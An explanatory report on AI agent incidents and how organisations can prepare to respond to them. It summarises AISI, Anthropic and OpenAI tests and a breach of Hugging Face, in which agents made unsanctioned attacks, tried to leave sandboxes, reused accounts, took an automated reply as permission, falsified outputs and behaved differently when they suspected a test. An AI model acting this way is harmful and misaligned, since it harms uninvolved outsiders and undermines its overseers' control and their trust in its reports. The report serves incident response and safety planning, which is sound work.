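The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so misconduct in one run made it easier in the next. A gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and Sol would arise by chance about one time in fifty, but that figure assumes independent runs and so doesn't hold here. AISI says that most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. A database could reasonably record these actions as one incident, ten or nineteen.

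The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence. They had about nine runs each on average, and a model that misbehaves in one run out of ten will show no misbehavior in nine runs nearly 40% of the time.

AISI followed this with a controlled comparison. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's models in simulated hacking exercises where previous attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the outside world, so nobody outside could be harmed, and the classifiers were off. GPT-6 Astra carried out a full attack on an uninvolved software project in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The older GPT-5.5 never did so, though it was tested on fewer scenarios.

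This is the best evidence that the rate itself rises as models improve, because three successive models from one developer faced the same kind of test and each did worse than the last. The main doubt is that a model may behave differently if it detects that its surroundings are fake. Souly and colleagues think this may have caused some of Astra's behaviour. However, some runs ended while the model was still stuck at an early stage, so a longer test might have given higher figures.

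Anthropic's own simulations don't show the same steady climb. The company's scenarios included hacking tasks whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope and ordinary coding tasks that an agent could complete only by pushing against the walls of its sandbox. The models appear here roughly from older to newer:

| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action (hacking) | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox (coding) |
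|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the most capable of these models, yet it never tried to leave the sandbox and was far less harmful than Mythos 5 in the hacking tasks. Bad behaviour mostly trends downward in the coding tasks. The hacking tasks show one very bad result in the middle and no clear trend around it. The absolute numbers probably overstate bad behaviour in ordinary use, because the automated tester was trying to draw it out. Anthropic is also wary of using them to rank its models too finely.

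Mythos 5 was an extreme case, but most recent models sometimes cheat, meaning that they take an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach their goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported in July that every model AISI had tested on its cyber evaluations sometimes cheated. Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

### Evidence that newer models are safer

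OpenAI claims that Astra is better behaved than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, OpenAI counted about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour from Astra as from Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra took fewer destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions and losing data, in simulated browsing and office work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes another OpenAI result, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

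OpenAI and AISI rank the two models in opposite orders, but both could be right. OpenAI's coding tasks resemble a normal working day, in which most tasks are possible and an agent has little to gain by overstepping. AISI looked for the conditions under which agents had already gone wrong: a hard task, failed attempts and an apparent way out. A model can improve in the first setting and get worse in the second. Minor incidents would then become rarer while the worst ones became more common, and an average over all tasks would hide this change. OpenAI was judging its own product, but I see no reason in the published figures to dismiss either result.

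Anthropic gave a different reason for optimism in July. Of the three models in its first report, only the newest, an internal research model, stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. Anthropic said this fitted a pattern of more advanced models responding better, but warned that three isolated cases were not a controlled comparison.

The warning was justified. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the point where the model had stopped, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays. Anthropic now says the original outcome may have been lucky. It is also no longer confident that the models sincerely believed they were in a simulation, because it found that they tended to explain away evidence to the contrary. Mythos 5.1 backed off in about 14% of replays from the same point, which is better but still too low to rely on.

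In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with the worst run from their own incident. They gave seven models a summary of the work so far, edited to make clear that the person under attack was real and uninvolved. Six of the seven frequently continued the attack, although they said when asked directly that doing so would harm real people. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never attacked. This may be real progress, but the researchers think part of the improvement came from the model suspecting more often that someone was testing its alignment, and nobody knows how it would behave without that suspicion.

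The safeguards around commercial products have improved more clearly. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the institute's testers went from needing minutes to needing several hours to find a general way around a model's safety rules between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. They could still get around the rules of every system they tested. Anthropic also found that the classifiers on its commercial models would have blocked the three attacks it initially disclosed.

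The testers had removed safeguards that customers normally have, which is a good reason not to apply the rates from these tests to a company's customer-service agent. The tests are still relevant to planning, because developers will keep running models without those safeguards to measure what the models can do, and the Hugging Face case showed that this can harm outsiders.

### What caused the differences

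Misconfiguration is the obvious common cause. In Anthropic's four cases, the internet connection should have been closed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* concludes that the problem was in the supply chain for evaluations, since one vendor had built all four, rather than four separate model failures. In AISI's exercise, some prompts wrongly led the agent to think it could not succeed without leaving the permitted scope, and, as OpenAI points out, nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet.

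But AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly. The open connection had been an ordinary feature of such tests for years, and AISI says that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." Misconfiguration and capability both contributed, at least in this case, because the open connection was harmless until agents became capable enough to exploit it.

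A few comparisons change one thing and hold the rest fixed, which makes them more informative about cause than any count of incidents:

- **Instructions.** Souly and colleagues added one line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most, unsanctioned attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. That is a bigger difference than the one between Astra and Sol in the main test.
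- **Training.** Anthropic built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, which none of its commercial models carried out. A variant of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks did so in 38% of runs. The ordinary Opus 4.8 never did.
- **Supervision.** In the same ten provocative scenarios, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. An automated message told it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as consent. Here nobody tested what a human answer would have done, though a plain "no" would presumably have stopped some of the attacks.

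All three concern whether an agent tries to overstep. Capability has a much clearer effect on whether it succeeds. In December AISI reported on a simulated company network that it had hardened against attack. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, and Sol failed every time. The typical cost of a success fell from $429 with the first model to $168 with the second. This means that an attempt that would have failed with Sol might now succeed, and that deliberate attackers can afford to try more often. It doesn't mean that these models can break into any well-defended company, because the network had no security staff watching it and several of its protections were missing or out of date.

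The data best support the claims that greater capability makes an attempt to overstep more likely to do damage, and that training and instructions strongly affect how often agents make such attempts. Wider use produces more incidents unless the rate of incidents per use falls at least as fast as use grows, which is a matter of arithmetic. The evidence is mixed on whether better models overstep more often in general. One good series of data, from OpenAI's models, supports that claim, but Anthropic's figures count against it.

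None of these studies measured products in ordinary use, where most organisations will have their incidents. To know its own incident rate, a deployer has to count its runs as well as its incidents. It also has to count near misses, because a handful of incidents a year is too few to show quickly whether a new model is better or worse than the old one.

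## Why a more capable system can be harder to respond to

People responding to an incident have to work out what the AI system is doing and stop it before it does much more. Seven things can make this hard: the system's speed, the number of agents acting together, doubt about whose system it is, unreliable records, behaviour that nobody can reproduce, spread into other organisations' systems, and dependence on the system that people need to stop. Only some of these get worse as the model becomes more capable. The rest come from wide use or from how people have connected the system to others, and most organisations can change those connections more easily than they can change the model.

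### Speed and numbers

Participants in NIST's May workshop warned, MeriTalk reports, that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. A simple formula shows what this depends on:

Actions before containment = agents × actions per agent per hour × response time in hours

Response time here runs from the first unwanted action to containment, so it includes detection time.

Suppose a travel company's agent starts changing bookings that nobody asked it to change, at a rate of 10 an hour, and the staff stop it after two hours. It has taken 20 actions, which one employee could check and mostly undo in an afternoon. Now suppose there are 700 agents and each takes 60 actions an hour. If the staff again take two hours to stop them, the agents will have taken 84,000 actions. To hold the total to 20, the staff would have to stop them within 1.7 seconds, before anybody could read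 the alert.

The second total is 4,200 times the first, with a factor of six coming from speed and a factor of 700 from the number of agents. Speed depends partly on capability, since a better model needs fewer attempts and less help, but the operator can also slow an agent down. The number of agents depends mainly on how the system is used, because somebody decides how many to start. Some systems weaken that control by letting agents create further agents for parts of a task. Hundreds of agents can work together only if they are able to cooperate and have a channel for doing so, and OpenAI's agents had both in July.

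The formula applies only if the number of agents stays constant. If agents recruit others, as they did in July, a delay allows many more actions. For example, if each agent takes 60 actions an hour and the number of agents starts at one and doubles every hour, they will take about 260 actions in two hours and about 22,000 in eight. Responding after eight hours instead of two therefore allows 85 times as many actions, compared with four times as many for a single agent.

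The attack on Hugging Face provides some real figures to compare with these. The agents together took roughly 17,600 recorded actions over about 108 hours, or about 163 an hour. The duration comes from the start and end times in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, a link post that quotes the company's report. On the busiest day, for which noze gives 7,677 actions, the rate was about 320 an hour. At that rate, limiting the total to 20 actions would have required a response in just under four minutes. An automatic cut-off could respond that quickly, and perhaps an alert person at a screen could too.

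The pace in the invented case of 700 agents is therefore about 130 times the recorded pace of the real attack. The true pace may have been higher, because investigators could count only the actions they recovered. The agents also did not all work on Hugging Face at the same time. Even so, this attack did not require a response within seconds, and stopping it within an hour or two would have prevented most of what followed.

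The number of actions is also a poor measure of harm. An agent that looks up hotel prices 84,000 times runs up a large bill for the company, while one that sends a single payment to the wrong account may lose the money for good. Harm depends on the number of attempts, the share that succeed, and the damage each success does. Capability has the most effect on the success rate, as AISI's tests on a hardened network showed.

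How much a faster response helps also depends on when the harm occurs. If an agent publishes a file of customer records, the harm may be complete after one action, and a faster response will prevent little of it. The company would have needed to deny the agent access to the file beforehand. In other incidents, an agent has to get through many steps before it reaches anything valuable, so each hour saved can limit the harm. The July attack, for example, took about three days to reach Hugging Face's data.

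### Finding out what happened

Responders who see unwanted activity need to know which system is acting, who operates it, and whether anybody told it to act that way. They can do some of their work without all the answers. Hugging Face cut off the agents a week before anyone knew who operated them, but only the operator could stop them at the source.

Attribution is uncertain mainly because agents are connected to, and act through, accounts and services that belong to other people. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical company that uses an agent to approve purchases and gives it broad access to finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through it. These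 actions are logged as the trusted agent's normal activity, so nobody investigates. Attribution becomes harder when agents are capable enough to find and use other people's accounts on their own, and when wide use increases the number of operators who might be responsible.

The same logs may be incomplete or false. In another of the directorate's scenarios, someone outside the IT department asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them. Even a weak model could do this if it had permission to delete the logs, but deliberate falsification requires more ability. METR found that agents had deliberately produced false outputs in more than 7% of the transcripts it examined from July, although the tests were easy to notice and it saw no successful change to the original records. This is evidence of attempted concealment, and a reason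 for investigators to check transcripts against records that the agents could not write to.

Faults are hard to reproduce, especially in longer tasks, because models usually choose their output partly at random. If an agent has a 99% chance of making the same choice as before at each step, and its choices are independent, it will exactly repeat a 100-step run about 37% of the time and a 1,000-step run about 0.004% of the time. Capability does not cause the randomness, but more capable models can take on longer tasks and so produce longer runs. When Anthropic replayed its research model's attack, the model seldom backed off as it had the first time.

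Most investigations do not need to reproduce an incident exactly. If an agent deletes a database in one replay out of five, its operator knows the agent is dangerous and can test a remedy, even if nobody ever learns why the original deletion happened. The immediate problem with not knowing the cause is that responders cannot tell how far the trouble extends. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that when people cannot observe the reasons for a system's decisions, they may fail to grasp the scope of an incident and suspend far more than necessary.

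### Other organisations and dependence

Incidents spread across several organisations almost entirely through connections. The July incident involved more than OpenAI and Hugging Face, the two companies usually named in accounts of it. OpenAI says its agents also used an account belonging to a customer of another company, which it does not name. They broke into an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, had put online. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. The organisations involved had separate staff and logs, and none of them could order another to act.

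The Mitiga executive who wrote in TechRadar says that about half of the roughly 30 incidents four developers disclosed between July and October also reached an outside party. The share among all incidents may well be lower, since developers have more reason to disclose an incident when it affects somebody outside. Ordinary deployers have a similar problem with their suppliers. The travel company can see what its agent did in the booking system, but ExecutiveGov reports that model providers, cloud companies and other vendors may control the technical records and the means of fixing the fault.

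As an AI system is used more widely, people come to depend on it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risk from unintended failures rises as AI becomes embedded in essential services. Capability contributes indirectly, because people hand more work to a system that does it well. If an agent has handled every booking at a travel company for a year, the company may no longer have enough staff who can do the work by hand, in which case stopping the agent would cause another incident.

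The evidence for the seven difficulties is uneven, and much of it comes from one attack:

| Difficulty | What somebody has measured | What remains an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 163 recorded actions an hour in the July attack | Agents will often outrun human responders |
| Many agents together | About 700 agents in the July attack | Agents in ordinary business use will join forces in this way |
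| Uncertain attribution | Four days from Hugging Face's disclosure to OpenAI's discovery | Attribution gets harder as models improve |
| Unreliable records | False outputs in over 7% of transcripts | Agents can hide serious misconduct from investigators |
| Behaviour that nobody can reproduce | The same outcome in 5.5% of Anthropic's replays | This often prevents people from finding the cause |
| Spread to other organisations | About half of disclosed incidents, by one vendor's count | Spread increases with capability |
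| Dependence | No comparable figure | Organisations will hesitate to stop systems they rely on |

These figures show that the difficulties are real, but none compares a weaker model with a stronger one in an otherwise identical incident. The claim that these difficulties grow with capability rests mostly on reasoning about how each one works.

### One supplier's fault

The best-documented case of a fault spreading through a shared supplier is the CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024, which did not involve AI. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update to software that its customers ran on Windows computers. The computers that received it crashed, and many could not restart. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Because many of CrowdStrike's customers were large organisations, airlines cancelled thousands of flights,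 hospitals postponed appointments, and banks and broadcasters lost service on the same day.

CrowdStrike responded quickly, withdrawing the update after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Technicians had to fix many of them by hand, one at a time, which took some organisations days. CrowdStrike's checks had missed the fault, and the company had sent the update to all its customers at once. Even customers who had chosen to delay new versions of the software received it, because the delay did not apply to this kind of update. CrowdStrike later began to release such updates in stages.

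Each customer had to use its own plan to deal with a fault it had not caused and could not have found. Help was also hard to get because everyone was calling the same supplier and contractors. A company could have handled the incident alone, but it became a crisis because it happened to so many companies at once.

Many deployers now run their agents on models from a handful of developers. Suppose a developer makes a faulty change to a model, 10,000 companies each have one agent running on it, and each agent takes 10 wrong actions an hour. If the developer reverses the change after 78 minutes, the agents will have taken 130,000 wrong actions, or 13 per company. Most of the companies could correct 13 wrong actions, such as bad bookings, without much trouble. But the developer has 10,000 customers asking what happened, and until it answers them, each may be searching its own systems for a fault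 that is in the model.

A hosted model is easier to repair than CrowdStrike's software in that the developer can restore the old version centrally, without anyone visiting a machine. But this doesn't undo the payments and deletions that agents made in the meantime. Companies that switch to a fallback may also find it overloaded because thousands of others have chosen the same one. A shared fault can also affect the models used to check what happened. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says the US agencies want key facts about an incident cross-checked by models from outside the family that caused it, presumably because related models may have the same blind spots.

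The CrowdStrike case establishes the pattern for security software, and extending it to AI models is a reasonable inference. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* lists "correlated failures" among the indirect effects of agents. Security experts seem to think the problem is worth some planning. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked response playbooks suited to AI's complicated supply chains third among the most cost-effective priorities but did not include them among the ten most important.

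### Are such accidents normal?

The theory that people most often use to explain this kind of failure is older than the systems it now describes. The sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, in response to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant five years earlier. He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems with two properties:

- **Interactive complexity** means that parts of the system affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators can't see or quickly understand.
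- **Tight coupling** means that one event follows another with little slack, so operators have no time to pause the process, isolate the failed part or find a substitute.

Perrow called accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, even if they are rare. Complexity makes a fault take longer to understand, and tight coupling leaves responders less time to understand it.

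*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) applies the theory to AI. It argues that giving AI components a broader role makes a system harder for its operators to understand, and so leads to more normal accidents. It also describes a dilemma for companies with many agents. Running everything through one central platform makes the system easier for staff to understand, but a fault in the platform reaches everything. If each department runs its own agents, a fault is less likely to spread directly, but the agents may interact in ways that nobody has considered.

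*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises a 2018 argument by Matthijs Maas that AI is prone to such accidents because it is complex and opaque, its interactions are fast, its designers have competing objectives, and developers race each other. Competition is a different sort of cause from complexity, because a company under pressure to release a model may skip a precaution it knows how to take and so have an accident it could have avoided.

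*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) recounts that Perrow later concluded that serious managerial failures, rather than inevitable consequences of the technology, had caused the chemical leak at Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the explosion at Chernobyl. The break-in at Hugging Face belongs at least partly with these cases because warnings were missed, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also stresses.

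The main reply to Perrow came from Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues, who studied organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents: aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants. These operations are complex and leave little room for delay. The researchers attributed the good record to habits such as constant training, close attention to small errors, and letting the person with the relevant knowledge make urgent decisions whatever their rank. Dietterich (2018) argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation of this kind, because powerful technology magnifies the effects of errors in the software or by its users.

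Perrow's supporters reasonably answer that a long period without a disaster may mean that an organisation is reliable or that it has been lucky. The political scientist Scott Sagan found a worrying number of near misses in the history of US nuclear weapons. Perrow's own theory is similarly difficult to test because it doesn't specify how soon an accident must happen, so years of safe operation are never clear evidence against it.

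The more practical difficulty with applying the high-reliability reply to AI is that the organisations in those studies had years to learn how their equipment fails. AI developers replace their models every few months, and even an experienced team may make wrong assumptions about the next model based on the last. One example is AISI's open internet connection, which it had judged acceptable with earlier models.

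Researchers in systems safety, a branch of engineering associated with Nancy Leveson, offer an approach that doesn't depend on settling whether accidents are inevitable. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies this approach to AI, attributes accidents to a system's whole structure, including its management. It advises engineers to look for hazards, meaning states of the system that precede a loss, and to remove them or make sure the system can recover from them. For the travel company, a hazard is an agent that can both read text from strangers and make payments without approval. The company can remove that hazard without predicting which text or payment would cause the loss.

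Whether Perrow's conditions apply depends on the deployment. There is no agreed scale for measuring complexity or coupling, so the entries below are judgements:

| Deployment | Unforeseen interactions | Little time or slack |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot drafts replies, which a clerk checks before sending | Few | No |
| One agent pays invoices automatically under fixed rules | Few | Yes |
| Many test agents share internal services, as at OpenAI | Many | Partly, because staff can pause the tests |
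| Agents at several companies order goods and pay each other without approval | Many | Yes |

Only the agents that trade with each other clearly meet both conditions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say agent systems are often "composed of tightly coupled, interdependent components", but give no figures for how often. OpenAI's test environment was certainly complex, as the agents' improvised message board showed. But nobody outside depended on the evaluation finishing that week, so OpenAI had enough slack to stop it, but did not.

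A chemical reactor is tightly coupled because of its chemistry, but the travel company's agents are tightly coupled only if the company lets them act without waiting. The company can add slack by holding large payments for an hour or asking a person to approve cancellations. This gives up some of the speed that made the agents attractive, so some companies will prefer not to do it.

### What works in the responders' favour

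Capable AI also helps responders. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that AI helped Hugging Face detect the intrusion and later reconstruct it, although the safety rules of some leading models hindered the analysis. Vectra AI's *Incident Response Automation* cites a 2025 study by the Ponemon Institute, in which organisations that used AI and automation extensively shortened the life cycle of a data breach by 80 days. Vectra sells such tools, and organisations that buy them probably also spend more on security overall, so the tools may not account for the whole reduction. The figure is still a reminder that ordinary breaches last for months, and in incidents that long, attackers gain more from going unnoticed than from acting in seconds.

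Faster tools don't help much when nobody has the authority or knowledge to use them. Saul (2026) told the NIST workshop that "the teams that respond well aren't faster". He said they had done the dull work of governance beforehand, including deciding what they could isolate without breaking the service. He was speaking from experience and gave no figures. The July incident supports his view, since OpenAI's longest delay began after one of its teams had already noticed the problem.

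Many AI failures are simple to deal with, even when the model is very capable. If a travel company's chatbot invents a refund rule, the company can correct the answer, honour the promise and repay the customers who relied on it. Greater capability does little to make this harder, and may make it easier if the model can find every conversation in which the false rule appeared.

A deployer can also give a capable model less to do. Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. The guidance, as quoted in the newsletter TinyFish, prioritises "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" over efficiency gains. Restricting agents this way gives up some of their benefit and won't protect a company from other people's agents, but it can directly limit how far an incident gets. If five agents are each limited to 12 actions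 an hour and the company responds in 20 minutes, they take 20 actions in total before containment, as many as the single slow agent takes with a two-hour response. A better model may do more damage with those 20 actions, so the company also has to choose which actions to allow.

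## Preparing a plan before anything goes wrong

During the summer of 2026, OpenAI's responders lacked answers to questions that could have been settled beforehand, such as who had to act on a strange observation and where each copy of a model was running. Two documents offer templates for settling such questions. O'Brien, Ee and Williams wrote one in 2023 for developers of advanced models, and three US agencies published the other in October 2026. Neither is mainly for companies that buy an agent, so most organisations will have to adapt them.

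### The framework of 2023

When O'Brien and colleagues wrote, most public work on dangerous models concerned tests before release. They asked what a developer should do about a dangerous model that customers were already using, and adapted NIST's 2012 guide into four stages. During preparation, the developer works out what disasters its model could plausibly cause, decides what evidence of each would trigger action, and writes down who does what. During monitoring and analysis, it gathers data on how the model behaves and how people use it, checks alerts, and passes serious ones to someone who can decide what to do. During execution, it carries out the correction, tells customers and authorities, and moves customers to a fallback. During recovery and follow-up, it repairs the model, restores service, and revises the plan.

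A scenario in which a company relaxes the query limit on a released model shows how the stages of incident response connect. The company has a playbook for cases where customers find a dangerous new use for a model. When its security staff learn from journalists that people are using agents built on the model against a small country's government, they call an emergency meeting with the head of information security. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, which it had listed beforehand. Compiling that list during the emergency would have been slow, because the company would first have had to find out what its customers used the model for. The company lifts the limit again only after spending several months identifying the culprits and tightening its controls.

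A trigger has to be specific enough for staff to recognise it when it occurs. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a model that might help people make biological weapons. The trigger is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism that requires the same abilities to design. The company then calls an emergency meeting, restricts access to safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous model until it has fixed the problem.

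O'Brien and colleagues described choices about the authority to restrict a model, but did not say who should have it. Software can act alone where people would be too slow, though only on dangers that somebody anticipated. A company can also let many people trigger a stop, as Toyota did with the Andon cord, which any worker on the line could pull to pause production. It can make the plan binding, for example by building a response into the software or accepting penalties for ignoring the plan. O'Brien and colleagues also wanted a chain of command for times when the top decision-makers are unavailable.

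The framework covers models already released to customers, so it leaves out internal evaluations like the one that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. It is also a proposal illustrated with invented cases, so it offers no evidence that following it helps companies respond better to incidents.

### The ten practices of October 2026

The agencies' document fills much of that gap. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, and adds that the practices may also apply to deployers. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA particularly had in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, which describes most of those involved in the July attack. The agencies group the ten practices into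 five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and protecting the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Limiting and shutting down unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before a restart |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public |

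Although the practices are voluntary, National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. If that happens, a company that ignored them could have trouble defending itself after an incident.

Much of practice 1 is about limiting what an agent can reach. The operator gives it only the access its task requires, limits its network connections to an approved list where possible, and routes them through a gateway that staff can monitor. Ideally, agents run on single-use infrastructure and communicate only through channels intended for that purpose. OpenAI's agents shared a service that outlasted individual runs, so later agents could find what earlier ones had left there. The agencies single out any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored, presumably because an operator would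 have to find a copy before shutting it down.

Under Practice 1, operators also tell agents clearly what the task includes and what is off limits. This takes almost no effort and works fairly well, but in Souly and colleagues' experiment Astra still carried out some unsanctioned attacks after such an instruction, which is a good reason to have the other controls as well.

The agencies tell operators to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They therefore want operators to have quick ways to block or terminate an agent, and a written policy, enforceable by software, for responding to defined scenarios. Operators should use both people and AI systems to test these controls before relying on them, but should use AI systems only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems.

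Under Practice 2, which deals with people, organisations should set criteria and a severity score for control incidents and near misses. The agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work, so each organisation has to write its own scale for now. Organisations should also run drills and give outsiders a channel for reporting incidents. CISA had learned the value of such a channel from an incident of its own. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) describes how a reporter told the agency in May 2026 that keys to its own cloud systems were in a public repository. The researcher who found them had sent nine emails without an answer. CISA then lost more time because it had no playbook for this kind of incident and had to write one while responding.

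Practice 2 also calls for independent auditors to examine how well the organisation can control its agents and detect incidents. Before a training run, evaluation or deployment starts or resumes, the organisation should assess the risks, and senior leaders should find them acceptable. One assessment can cover several runs. This would have required OpenAI's leaders to consider the decision to resume evaluations on July 7, but it would have helped only if somebody had told them about the agents' message board.

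The Mitiga executive who complained in TechRadar that the agencies wrote for laboratories also argues that this leaves victims exposed. He sells security services, but his argument has some merit. Executive Gov reports that a task group in NIST's AI consortium gave feedback on the practices, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST planned the group as a forum for organisations that develop and evaluate such agents. Under the practices, operators should accept reports from affected third parties and notify them, but a victim can report to an operator only if it knows who the operator is, and Hugging Face did not know this when it disclosed the attack.

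Companies attacked by somebody else's agents can use existing guidance on intrusions, which covers most of what Hugging Face had to do in July. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on adopting agents, which CISA (2026) co-published, is little help to them because it is mainly about agents an organisation chooses to run.

### A plan for a bank

Suppose a regional bank buys an agent from the developer of the underlying model and uses it to handle disputed card payments. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their accounts, freezes stolen cards and refunds charges of up to $200. It deals with 480 disputes a day. The bank's plan has to cover eight things: an inventory of agents and their permissions, the authority to stop them, an on-call rota, severity levels, triggers, arrangements with the supplier, a fallback, and the logs to keep.

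Saul recommends starting the inventory with every "non-human identity", meaning the accounts, keys and roles that software uses. For each agent, the bank records which systems the agent can read, which it can change, and how to cut each connection. Without this list, the person on duty has to guess which account to disable, and may disable one that the cash machines also use. Banks' inventories are often incomplete. Mondaq's *NYDFS Sets Important Expectations For Part 500 Risk Assessments* reports that New York's financial regulator lists incomplete asset coverage as a recurring gap in risk assessments, and expects the assessments to cover AI too.

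At every hour, one person on the rota must have the authority to stop the agent without asking anyone, and a named deputy must be ready to take over. Weekend cover matters because OpenAI's alert of June 27, the outage of July 4, the first theft of data from Hugging Face on July 11 and the alert of July 19 all fell on a Saturday or Sunday.

The bank can work out how quickly the on-call manager must act from the most money the agent could lose in an hour. If the bank caps refunds at 60 an hour, a faulty agent can pay out at most $12,000 an hour. If the bank is willing to lose $6,000 to a single fault, someone must stop the refunds within 30 minutes of the first wrong refund. Monitoring may take up to 10 minutes to raise an alert, which leaves the manager 20 minutes. A bank that cannot always have a manager available to respond that quickly could lower the cap to 15 refunds an hour. This would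 allow two hours to stop the refunds instead of 30 minutes, but customers would have to wait for refunds at busy times.

The manager often won't know whether an alert is real. Suppose stopping refunds for an hour costs the bank $600 in overtime and delays, while a real fault would cost $12,000 in the same hour. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real exceeds 600 ÷ 12,000, or 5%, so the manager should stop the refunds unless they have a good reason not to. The calculation would be different for a hospital agent that watches patients' vital signs, because stopping it could harm someone unless nurses were ready to take over.

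The bank might use these severity levels, with the times counted from the alert:

| Level | Example | Who decides, and how soon | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | One customer gets a wrong answer or refund | Head of the disputes team, within one working day | Correct the mistake and record it; the agent keeps running |
| 2. Serious | Wrong refunds continue, all within the agent's limits | On-call manager, within 20 minutes | Remove the agent's power to make refunds |
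| 3. Major | The agent exceeds its limits or exposes customers' data | On-call manager, within 10 minutes; head of operational risk takes charge within an hour | Stop the agent and start the fallback |
| 4. Crisis | Thousands of customers lose money, or the agent keeps acting after staff have tried to stop it | Anyone on duty, within 5 minutes; chief executive or a named deputy takes charge within an hour | Cut all the agent's connections and call the developer |

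Each level needs triggers that a tired employee can check without much interpretation. The trigger for level 2 might be five wrong refunds in an hour, and for level 3 it might be a single action on a list of things the agent must never do. If the agent gets past one of its limits, the incident is level 3 even if no customer has lost anything, because the bank can no longer assume that the agent's other limits will hold. Staff who are unsure which of two levels applies choose the higher one and lower it later if they were wrong. Many people can be allowed to stop the agent, but only the head of operational risk should be able to restart it.

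### What the bank needs from the developer

The bank can do a good deal by itself, but some of the work is possible only for the company that runs the model:

| Task | What the bank can do | What only the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the harm | Revoke the agent's access to accounts and payments | Withdraw the model from all customers |
| Find the cause | Study its own records of messages and refunds | Examine the model and the records on the developer's servers |
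| Fix the fault | Change the agent's instructions, limits and permissions | Retrain the model or repair a faulty update |
| Find out how far it spread | Identify its own affected customers | Check whether other companies have the same fault |

The bank can handle the most urgent task alone, as long as the agent reaches accounts and payments through logins that the bank controls. The bank should check this before signing the contract. Otherwise, it might have to wait for the developer to respond while the refunds continue.

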